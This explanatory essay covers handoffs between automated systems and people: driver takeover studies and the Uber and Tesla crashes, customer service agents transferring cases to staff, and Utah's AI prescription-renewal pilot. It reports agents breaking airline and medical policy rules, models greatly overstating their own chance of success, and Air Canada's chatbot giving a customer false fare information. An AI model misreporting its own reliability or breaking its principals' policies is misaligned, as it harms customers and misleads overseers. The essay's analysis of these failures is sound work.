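Regulators have also made the task harder by allowing higher speeds. The original regulation limited systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. A car travels about 167 metres in ten seconds at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one, so it has to detect some problems much further ahead to give the driver the same warning time.

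### How quickly people respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. The car issues a request to take over, or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button. The average across 520 sets of results was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

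Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what makes people slower or faster.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Having other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | 0.29 seconds slower |
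| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Getting a request, compared with having to notice the hazard unaided | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | 1.00 second faster |
| Getting a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain. The effect of holding a device is better supported and easy to explain, since the driver has to put the device down and move their hands to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. A film on the car's own screen is a safer distraction, especially if the car can switch it off.

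Drivers did better on a second attempt, which suggests that the overall average is too optimistic. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, while a real driver might not have had a request to take over for weeks. The result for anticipation also supports scheduling handoffs, as trucking companies do at their terminals.

At 65 mph, or about 29 metres a second, the distance a car covers during an average takeover is:

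29 × 2.72 ≈ 79 metres

If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 60 metres to stop. The total is about 140 metres even if the driver immediately makes the right decision, and slower responses add a lot more.

| Time before the driver acts | Distance covered at 65 mph |
|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (average of all results) | 79 metres |
| 3.61 seconds (average when holding a device) | 105 metres |
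| 10 seconds (earliest normal start of the car's own stop under the UN rules) | 291 metres |
| 19.79 seconds (slowest average) | 575 metres |

The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't mean that they were in danger. Drivers take longer when they have more time, and they may use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, as a careful driver should. Very fast takeovers can be a bad sign, since they tend to happen in emergencies.

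Average response times are also a poor guide to the drivers who matter most. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may result from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that the reported averages leave out participants who never responded. If a fleet of cars makes a million requests a year and the driver is asleep for one in 10,000 of them, the cars would have to stop by themselves 100 times a year, however quickly the other drivers responded.

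### Touching the wheel and understanding the scene

Many of the experiments counted a takeover as complete once the driver had turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either before noticing a car in the next lane. Some studies found that people who had little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

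An earlier review of 11 studies, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers given longer warnings took over more slowly but better, and concluded that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate. The UN regulation's ten seconds therefore has some support. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their own results can't establish a safe warning time, because they measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Only five of the 129 studies they analysed used a real car, and people in a simulator may respond differently because they know they can't get hurt.

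The UN regulation partly addresses the risk that a driver will take hold of the wheel without understanding the situation. If a driver responds to a takeover request only by holding the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it gives up control, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. This is better than relying on the hands alone, but a driver can look at the road without understanding why the car issued the request.

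### Why Mercedes withdrew Drive Pilot

Mercedes has stopped offering Drive Pilot in the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon, in the United States and Germany. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the company had "temporarily scrapped" the system, which had reached American customers in late 2023.

Mercedes's Drive Pilot had a small operating domain. According to Carscoops, a car news site, it could drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h (37 mph) in the United States. The only states where it worked were California and Nevada. An American driver could therefore watch a film in a motorway traffic jam but had to take over when the traffic sped up. A notice from Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) describes a software update that let Drive Pilot work in more situations, including certain construction zones.

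WardsAuto, a trade publication, reports that Mercedes reconsidered after reviewing the system's value to customers and the difficulty of getting approval state by state. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions rising costs and changes among suppliers. None of these reports says that drivers were failing to take over safely, so the withdrawal is evidence about the business case for level 3, not its safety.

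Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with level 2 systems that cover many more roads. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that one of them will let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It is due in Germany at the end of 2026 and across the United States during 2027. Another handles city streets, including junctions and traffic lights. Drivers have to supervise both systems the whole time.

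Mercedes's new cars will do more of the driving, at more than twice Drive Pilot's American speed limit, but Mercedes will take less responsibility for it, which also makes the cars cheaper to build. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes would mainly have to add backup steering, braking and power to reach level 3, and that it still plans to offer level 3 at up to 81 mph.

The change replaces takeovers that the car requests with the kind of handoff in which people get the least help. If a hands-free car makes a mistake every few thousand miles, the driver has to notice it without a prompt after weeks in which nothing went wrong. Mercedes is selling a different system and is open about the driver's role, so the change isn't boundary erosion in itself.

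### The operator in Tempe

This kind of supervision can fail fatally. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car was driving itself with an employee behind the wheel when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

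| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar detected the pedestrian, but the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised an emergency and began to hold back its braking for one second. |
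| About 1 second | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator turned the wheel. |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, even though Uber's operators had encountered this and trained for it.

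Uber suppressed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The one-second delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash entirely. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In a Volvo simulation that assumed perfect sensors, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

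All of this left the operator as the main protection, and she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. The NTSB treats such long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Bainbridge's half-hour limit can't fully explain her distraction, because she started the show before the trip began.

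The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That window is close to the average takeover time in the experiments, so Uber's design left little margin even for an attentive operator.

About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars. This person had sat in the passenger seat and taken notes on a laptop. Uber gave the driver a tablet that simplified the note-taking, so it could run more cars with the same staff. But the second person could also spot a hazard or notice that the driver was looking at a phone, and Uber's justification didn't address the loss of this protection. This looks like a clear case of boundary erosion, because Uber weakened the human role without showing that one person could do it safely.

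Uber's software enforced part of its operating domain by allowing self-driving only on routes the company had already mapped. The car was on one of these routes when it crashed. Restricting a car to mapped routes can't protect people from hazards on those routes that the system handles badly.

### Autopilot outside its operating domain

Tesla described where drivers should use Autopilot, its level 2 system, but didn't stop them from using it elsewhere. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, according to BloombergNEF, but its software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph.

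In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. Tesla responded publicly that Autopilot significantly improves safety (Fortune, 2017). Even if that is true, Tesla could have kept the benefit on suitable highways while blocking Autopilot on other roads.

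In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash, in Delray Beach, Florida. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that the five-mile stretch of road where it happened had about 34 junctions and private driveways. Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without crossing traffic, and the system didn't treat the truck as a threat. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too much on the system. It also said Tesla contributed to the crash by not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

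The other five carmakers told the NTSB how they would act on the recommendations, but four years later Tesla still hadn't officially responded, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Tesla's general position is that Autopilot only assists drivers, who should always pay attention. This position is coherent for a level 2 system, since a driver who supervises constantly can also decide where to use it. But it depends on constant attention, which people are bad at sustaining, and a driver may not know which road features the software can't handle.

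A better objection is that a strict boundary creates new handoffs. A car that switched off its steering whenever it left an approved highway could surprise an inattentive driver. Uber had already dealt with this problem in its test cars, which sounded an alert before they left the mapped area. If the operator didn't take over, they sounded another and gradually slowed down. A carmaker can also prevent drivers from switching the system on in the wrong place, which requires no handoff.

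The NTSB could only make recommendations. NHTSA, which can pursue recalls, began investigating Autopilot in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The recall's software update added stronger alerts and more checks on the driver, including when the car was off the highways Autopilot was designed for, but it didn't confine Autopilot to those highways. In April 2024, after more crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate.

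### Better warnings and driver monitoring

Defenders of shared driving argue that these failures come from poor design, and that carmakers can fix them with earlier warnings and better monitoring. The evidence for warnings is fairly good. In the experiments, sounds and vibrations sped up drivers' responses, and more time generally improved the quality of those responses. Carmakers can give drivers more time by using longer-range sensors or by getting information about hazards ahead from other vehicles. But a car can warn the driver only after it recognises a problem, and in Tempe the car didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

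Monitoring the driver can help when the car fails to detect that the driver should take over, because it keeps the driver watching, but how well it works depends on what the car measures. After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before getting a warning, and took the type of road into account, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. But in March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a barrier in Mountain View, California, while its driver was probably playing a game on a phone. The NTSB found that ineffective monitoring had contributed to the driver's inattention. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel without paying attention, just as a person can fill in Bainbridge's log without paying attention.

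Cameras that track the driver's eyes are more promising. Uber installed them when it resumed testing in December 2018. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system immediately alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had also restored the second operator, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and cut its top test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. The NTSB thought that the new monitoring and the second operator began to address the problem. But Uber made so many changes at once that nobody could tell how much the cameras contributed. Uber's tests also differed from private driving, where there is no second operator or supervisor.

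Uber already had cameras pointing at its operators before the crash, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, usually by checking after someone reported a possible violation. A system that responds within seconds can interrupt a distraction before it causes harm, while a recording is mostly useful for explaining it afterwards.

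Even the best camera can't measure what a driver has understood from looking at the road. To find out whether monitoring and longer warnings produce safe takeovers, researchers need to measure what drivers do after they touch the wheel. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish each takeover time, along with how hard the driver braked or steered and how close the car came to a collision. Carmakers could collect the same data from real cars, including cases where the driver didn't respond.

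## Customer service agents that transfer cases to people

Taking over a customer service case is easier than taking over a level 3 car. An employee who takes over a refund request can usually read the conversation first, because the customer can wait a few minutes, while a driver has only seconds to understand the road ahead. Choosing which cases to transfer is harder than the transfer itself, since an agent that has misunderstood a request can still write a confident and polite reply.

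A customer service agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of the conversation. The company supplies a list of tools, a written policy and a way to transfer the customer to a person.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a trip. The agent looks up the booking, checks it against the policy, asks the customer to confirm and then calls the cancellation tool. If the customer has already flown the first leg, the policy doesn't let the agent cancel, so the agent should transfer the case to a person.

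Researchers often test customer service agents on tau-bench, in which a second language model plays the customer. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each meant to have one correct outcome under the policy. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the test to Japanese, reports that some tasks are impossible to solve or have no single right answer, so the scores are only approximate.

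### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

A company can write its policy into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or it can enforce the rules in the harness and tools. For example, a payment tool can reject any refund above $100, and an airline's cancellation tool could check the flight's status and reject requests that break the policy, regardless of the model's output.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, compared the two approaches on the airline tasks from a later version of tau-bench, on CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants, and on MedAgentBench, which tests assistants that work with medical records. They first checked which rules in each policy ordinary code could enforce.

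| Policy | Rules that code can enforce |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |
| Total | 93 of 126 (74%) |

All but five of the 93 rules need only simple checks. For example, the cancellation tool can compare the customer's ID with the name on the ticket. The medical result is less certain than the others because MedAgentBench had no such policy and the researchers used language models to write one.

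Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the checks. The prompt contained the full policy both times.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

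With the checks on, violations of these rules necessarily fell to zero, because the code rejects any action that would break one. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without the checks. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a rejected action returns an error message, which gives the agent a chance to try something else. The gains on the 50 airline tasks are small and could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the checks reduced the number of tasks completed.

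Newer models probably break fewer rules; GPT-5 broke fewer than GPT-4o. But a check in code adds little overhead, and it still works when a customer tries to trick the model. Without the checks, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule 62% of the time in a set of medical tasks designed to provoke violations.

The remaining quarter of the rules, which are harder to enforce in code, concern the agent's tone, the order in which it asks questions, whether it invents information, and matters of judgment. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "you owe me for the hotel" would get nothing. A company has to choose between enforcing a slightly wrong rule in code and relying on the model to follow a better one.

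The study also supports giving agents narrow jobs. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security tests for AI agents and found that 85% stated no verifiable rules. The five tests whose verifiable rules applied to all their tasks were all for agents with a specific job. This fits Khlaaf's argument for assessing one use at a time.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Checks on tools can't prevent an agent from giving false information, which can also be expensive. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While Moffatt was looking for flights, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Moffatt booked a flight, and employees later explained that the airline didn't allow customers to apply after booking.

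Air Canada argued that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure. According to Law360, the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected the idea. The tribunal found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. According to Business Law Today, it also held that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another, though this was a tribunal's decision rather than a court's.

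The chatbot was probably much simpler than today's agents, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A company is responsible for the answers its software gives customers. But Moffatt had to bring a claim to get the money, and many customers wouldn't do that for a few hundred dollars, so the company may pay for only a fraction of the harm its agent causes.

### When a transfer is worth its cost

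A company can decide when to transfer a case by comparing the expected cost of each option. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets the case wrong, and *q* the probability that a person does after a transfer. An error costs *C*, and a transfer costs *h*, which is mostly the employee's time.

If the agent keeps the case, the expected cost is *pC*. If it transfers the case, the company pays for the transfer and may still face an error, so the expected cost is *h* + *qC*. The transfer is cheaper when:

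*pC* > *h* + *qC*

Dividing by *C* gives the rule:

*p* > *q* + *h*/*C*

Suppose an error costs $500, a transfer costs $8, and people get 2% of transferred cases wrong. The threshold is 0.02 + 8/500 = 0.036, so the agent should transfer any case it has more than a 3.6% chance of getting wrong.

| Situation | *C* | *h* | *q* | Transfer when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $500 | $8 | 0.02 | 0.036 |
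| Transfer costed at $20 | $500 | $20 | 0.02 | 0.060 |
| People receive cases without context | $500 | $8 | 0.05 | 0.066 |
| Both changes | $500 | $20 | 0.05 | 0.090 |
| Company pays for only a tenth of the harm | $50 | $8 | 0.02 | 0.180 |

The company might use $20 instead of $8 if it also counts the time customers spend waiting. This raises the threshold to 6%, so the agent keeps more cases.

Poor handoffs have a similar effect. A case that the agent has a 5% chance of getting wrong has an expected cost of $25. A transfer with full context costs $8 + $10 = $18, so the case should go to a person. If the employee doesn't receive the conversation and has to start again, *q* rises to 0.05 and the transfer costs $33. The agent should then keep the case, even though a well-informed person would handle it better. Fixing the handoff would make more sense, because a summary that brings *q* back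 down to 0.02 saves $15 on each transferred case, almost twice the $8 cost of the transfer itself.

In the last row, customers bear most of the cost of errors. An error still causes $500 of harm, but the company pays only $50 of it on average, so it saves money by letting the agent keep cases with up to an 18% chance of error. The formula gives a fair result only if *C* includes the customer's losses.

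*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for the simpler case in which people never make mistakes, and proves that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the agent knows its own chance of error. Real conversations are more complicated because the agent can ask another question before it decides. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) shows that when an agent can transfer at any point during its work, the best threshold generally changes as the work progresses. Shaikh's agent transfers to a stronger model, not to a person, but the reasoning is similar.

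### Agents that misjudge their own chance of error

The rule depends on *p*, which nobody observes directly. Suppose an agent estimates a 2% chance of getting a certain kind of case wrong, when the true figure is 10%. It keeps all of these cases without signaling a problem, at an expected cost of $50 each, although a transfer would cost $18. The company loses an average of $32 per case.

Evidence suggests that such mistakes are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. The accuracy above which they acted without help more often than not also differed greatly. It was about 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and about 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore change how many cases reach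 its staff without changing its policy.

Agents can be even more overconfident on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to review finished coding work by agents built on the same model and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
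| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These were difficult programming tasks, so the gaps would probably be smaller for refunds. But the threshold in the starting example is only 3.6%, so an agent could miss it with a gap much smaller than 40 points. Kaddour and colleagues also found that asking the models for their confidence partway through a task didn't help much. The models' confidence often fell as they worked, but it fell about as much on tasks they went on to complete as on tasks they failed.

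Training can reduce the problem. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome of simulated tasks. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, but 12 points is still more than three times the threshold. The trained agent was better at predicting which tasks it would fail than at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task.

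DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had more success in training a model to apply the transfer rule. It made almost perfect decisions when the prompt included a reliable accuracy figure. When they removed the figure, the model made one up, usually one that was too high, and then did the arithmetic correctly. So the agent can apply the formula, but it needs a good estimate of *p*.

The company can measure the agent's error rate instead of relying on the agent's own estimate. It can sort cases into types and have people review a random sample of each. If reviewers check 82 cases of one type and find no errors, the company can rule out an error rate above 3.6% for that type with 95% confidence. This takes days, whereas a trucking company may need years to learn much about fatal crashes. The agent's stated confidence can still help the company decide which cases to review first. *Uncertainty Decomposition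 for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found such scores useful for ranking cases, but not as probabilities unless someone recalibrates them.

Sorting cases by type won't identify every case that should go to a person, because two complaints about a late parcel can differ in what the customer has left out. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that agents handled complaints well when there was a clear remedy, such as a replacement or a corrected charge, but did worse when they had to work out what information they were missing.

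There is some evidence that agents can transfer cases well. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers in a regulated industry and routes them to the right team. In testing, more than 90% of its transfers were warranted, and it made more than 90% of the transfers it should have made. This is a good result for a first version, although the tests used synthetic scenarios. If the agent made exactly 90% of the transfers it should, 100 of every 1,000 distressed customers who needed a person would not get one.

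### What happens after a transfer

The best evidence on the quality of transfers comes from an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose about half the workers to supervise an AI agent, which handled a small set of standard requests. The others handled every chat themselves.

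Each of the agent's chats had a human supervisor who could take over at any time. An algorithm also transferred chats to the supervisor when it detected a request that the agent couldn't handle or signs that the customer was upset. Supervisors took over 65% of the 11,069 chats, even though Alibaba had chosen requests that the agent was supposed to be able to resolve.

Wang and colleagues compared each kind of chat with similar ones that people handled from the start. They measured chat length on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows the results converted to percentages.

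| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers who came back within a week about the same issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm transferred it for a technical reason | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm transferred it because the customer was upset | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) |
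| Agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

Technical transfers worked well. They took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as if they had talked to a person from the start. Transfers of upset customers went badly and tended to come late in the chat, after the customer had become frustrated. Supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so earlier.

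Wang and colleagues conclude that timing matters, and that workers put less effort into chats they see as lost causes. After taking over from the agent, workers sent upset customers fewer messages than other customers (an average of 8.9 versus about 10) and offered them fewer solutions. Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid for these chats by volume, so workers earned nothing extra for spending longer calming someone down, while pay for their other chats also depended on quality.

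However, the experiment didn't randomise the timing of transfers. The researchers matched chats on traits such as issue type and customer history, but they couldn't match on how angry a customer would become. Some customers who got upset with the agent would have been upset with a person too. The drop of 0.93 points therefore probably overstates the damage from late transfers, and a difference of one message in ten seems too small to explain most of the drop. A company could settle the question by randomly transferring some customers at the first sign of annoyance and others later.

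Deploying the agent did help other customers. Workers who supervised it were less distracted during the chats they handled themselves, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, service became slightly faster with no clear change in quality. The agent handled so few chats that even a large drop in their ratings hardly affected the average, so a company that looked only at its overall rating could miss the drop.

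### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month. These chats made up two-thirds of the total and took less than two minutes to resolve on average, according to CX Dive. Klarna also said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024).

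In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had given cost too much weight when it organised its customer service. "What you end up having is lower quality," he told Bloomberg, as quoted by Fortune (2025). Klarna began recruiting people who could log in and work remotely, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type of setup". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company hoped these recruits would eventually replace the few thousand agents it outsourced. Siemiatkowski also promised that customers could always reach a human, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*.

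Klarna never stopped using the AI assistant, which was still handling two-thirds of inquiries in 2025. Klarna changed who was available for the remaining cases and how easily customers could reach them, and many people took this as proof that the AI had failed. By early 2026 Klarna said the assistant's output was equal to that of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, which describes human help as becoming a premium service.

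Klarna's headline numbers don't show how often the assistant was right. The two-thirds figure is the share of chats it handled, and "700 agents" measures how much work it did. The 25% drop in repeat issues that Klarna reported in 2025 is better evidence, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the original rate or which cases it covers. Siemiatkowski's admission comes close to describing boundary erosion, because Klarna expanded the AI's role mainly because of cost and recognised the loss of quality afterwards. Klarna then strengthened the human role again.

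### Paying for cases closed without a person

Companies that sell these agents often charge for each case the agent closes. Decagon, for example, mainly charges either for every conversation or only for those its agent fully resolves without a human, according to Sacra's *Outcome-based support pricing threatens Intercom*. Under the second arrangement, the vendor earns nothing from a conversation that its agent transfers to a person.

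In the earlier example of a $500 case that an agent has a 10% chance of getting wrong, the company that bought the agent would save $32 on average by sending the case to a person. But a vendor that charges 99 cents for each closed case loses that fee if its agent transfers the case, and the vendor usually doesn't pay for the error. The vendor also decides how to train and adjust the agent, so even a small incentive could affect thousands of decisions.

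The share of cases an agent closes depends on how a closed case is defined. Intercom sells an agent called Fin for 99 cents an outcome, or $1.99 for phone calls. It counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms it or doesn't request more help after Fin answers, so a customer who gives up can be counted the same way as one who is satisfied. A phone call counts as resolved if Fin has given at least one answer and the call then disconnects "for any reason". A customer's silence is weak evidence of success, since 43% of all chats on Taobao led to another contact about the same issue within seven days.

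Vendors reply that this pricing puts the risk on them, because the customer pays nothing when the agent fails. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* argues that the pricing ties Intercom's success to its customers' results. This is reasonable, since a vendor that charged for every message would profit from long, useless conversations, and a vendor whose agent gave bad answers would eventually lose the contract.

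Intercom has also changed its prices in a way that partly answers the objection. Since 12 March 2026, it has charged for certain handoffs as well as for resolutions, which it says gives companies more control over how Fin handles complex requests. If a company sets up a procedure in which Fin collects the details of an insurance claim and then passes the claim to an employee, Intercom earns 99 cents, the same as for a resolution (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, price table).

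This removes the penalty for transfers that the company planned in advance, but not for unplanned ones, when an agent turns out halfway through a conversation to be unable to handle the case. Intercom also doesn't charge for a call in which the customer asks for a person, which is fair to the buyer but means that Intercom earns more if the customer never asks.

The buyer has a similar incentive. When an agent closes a case for 99 cents, the buyer avoids the $8 cost of a transfer, and the manager responsible can report the saving that month. The cost of a wrong answer comes later and often falls on another department or the customer. A manager whose target is the share of cases closed without a person has a reason to make human staff hard to reach, whatever the vendor charges.

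*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system in which the model can propose transferring a customer to a person, but fixed rules in the code decide whether the transfer happens, based partly on the customer's earlier requests. Asking once for a person doesn't automatically produce a transfer. Such rules can prevent needless transfers, but a company under pressure to cut costs could also easily tighten them until few customers reach a person.

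A contract could instead reward correct decisions about transfers. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a test that checks whether the agent transferred a conversation when it should have. The agent fails if it keeps a case that warranted a transfer or transfers one it could have handled. Giving the customer a phone number or a link to a help page doesn't count as a transfer. If a vendor earned the same fee for a warranted transfer as for a resolved case, and had to refund the fee when the customer came back within a week, it would have much less reason to keep cases that people should handle.

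## Prescription renewals by AI, with doctors for the exceptions

A company that sells customer service agents has a lot of say in which cases its agent handles, but Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, needs the state's agreement. Utah announced the pilot in January 2026. It covers drugs patients already take, mostly for long-term conditions. Doctors handle the exceptions and, in the first phase, also approve every renewal.

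The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust such rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic proposed the drug list and safety rules, and the state asked clinicians to review them before the launch.

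### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient first verifies their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle. The AI reads the label, matches the name and searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription.

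It then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, whether the patient has had side effects or new illnesses, and whether they have had the appropriate blood tests. It also checks allergies and interactions with other drugs. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot change the dose or start a new drug.

The AI must transfer the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, if the patient may have a complication, or if the case is too complex. The agreement doesn't define "too complex". Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one. But if a patient doesn't mention that a blood test last month showed failing kidneys, the AI has no reason to transfer the case, because Surescripts won't show the test result.

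A truck that can't continue can park, but refusing to renew a prescription may put the patient at risk. A patient who suddenly stops taking propranolol, a heart drug on Doctronic's list, can suffer chest pain or even a heart attack. When the AI can't read a label or match a name, the patient gets an email address for technical support, not a doctor. Utah pharmacists can often dispense an emergency refill from their own records, which would be a good fallback if Doctronic told patients about it.

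### What is on the list

The list has 192 entries, from vitamin E to drugs for heart failure. Software can enforce it exactly, just as a payment tool can enforce a refund limit. The list excludes controlled substances and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

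The last exclusion doesn't match the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors normally set using blood tests. According to the memo, kidney tests also matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. This weakens the office's case for having Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records but not require it. Its reasoning was partly that the list leaves out the drugs for which records matter most.

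The office also argues that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without full records. It estimates that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. These points are fair, but an emergency refill is a stopgap, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days and then renew it again. The memo concedes that a patient's history is most informative in long-term treatment.

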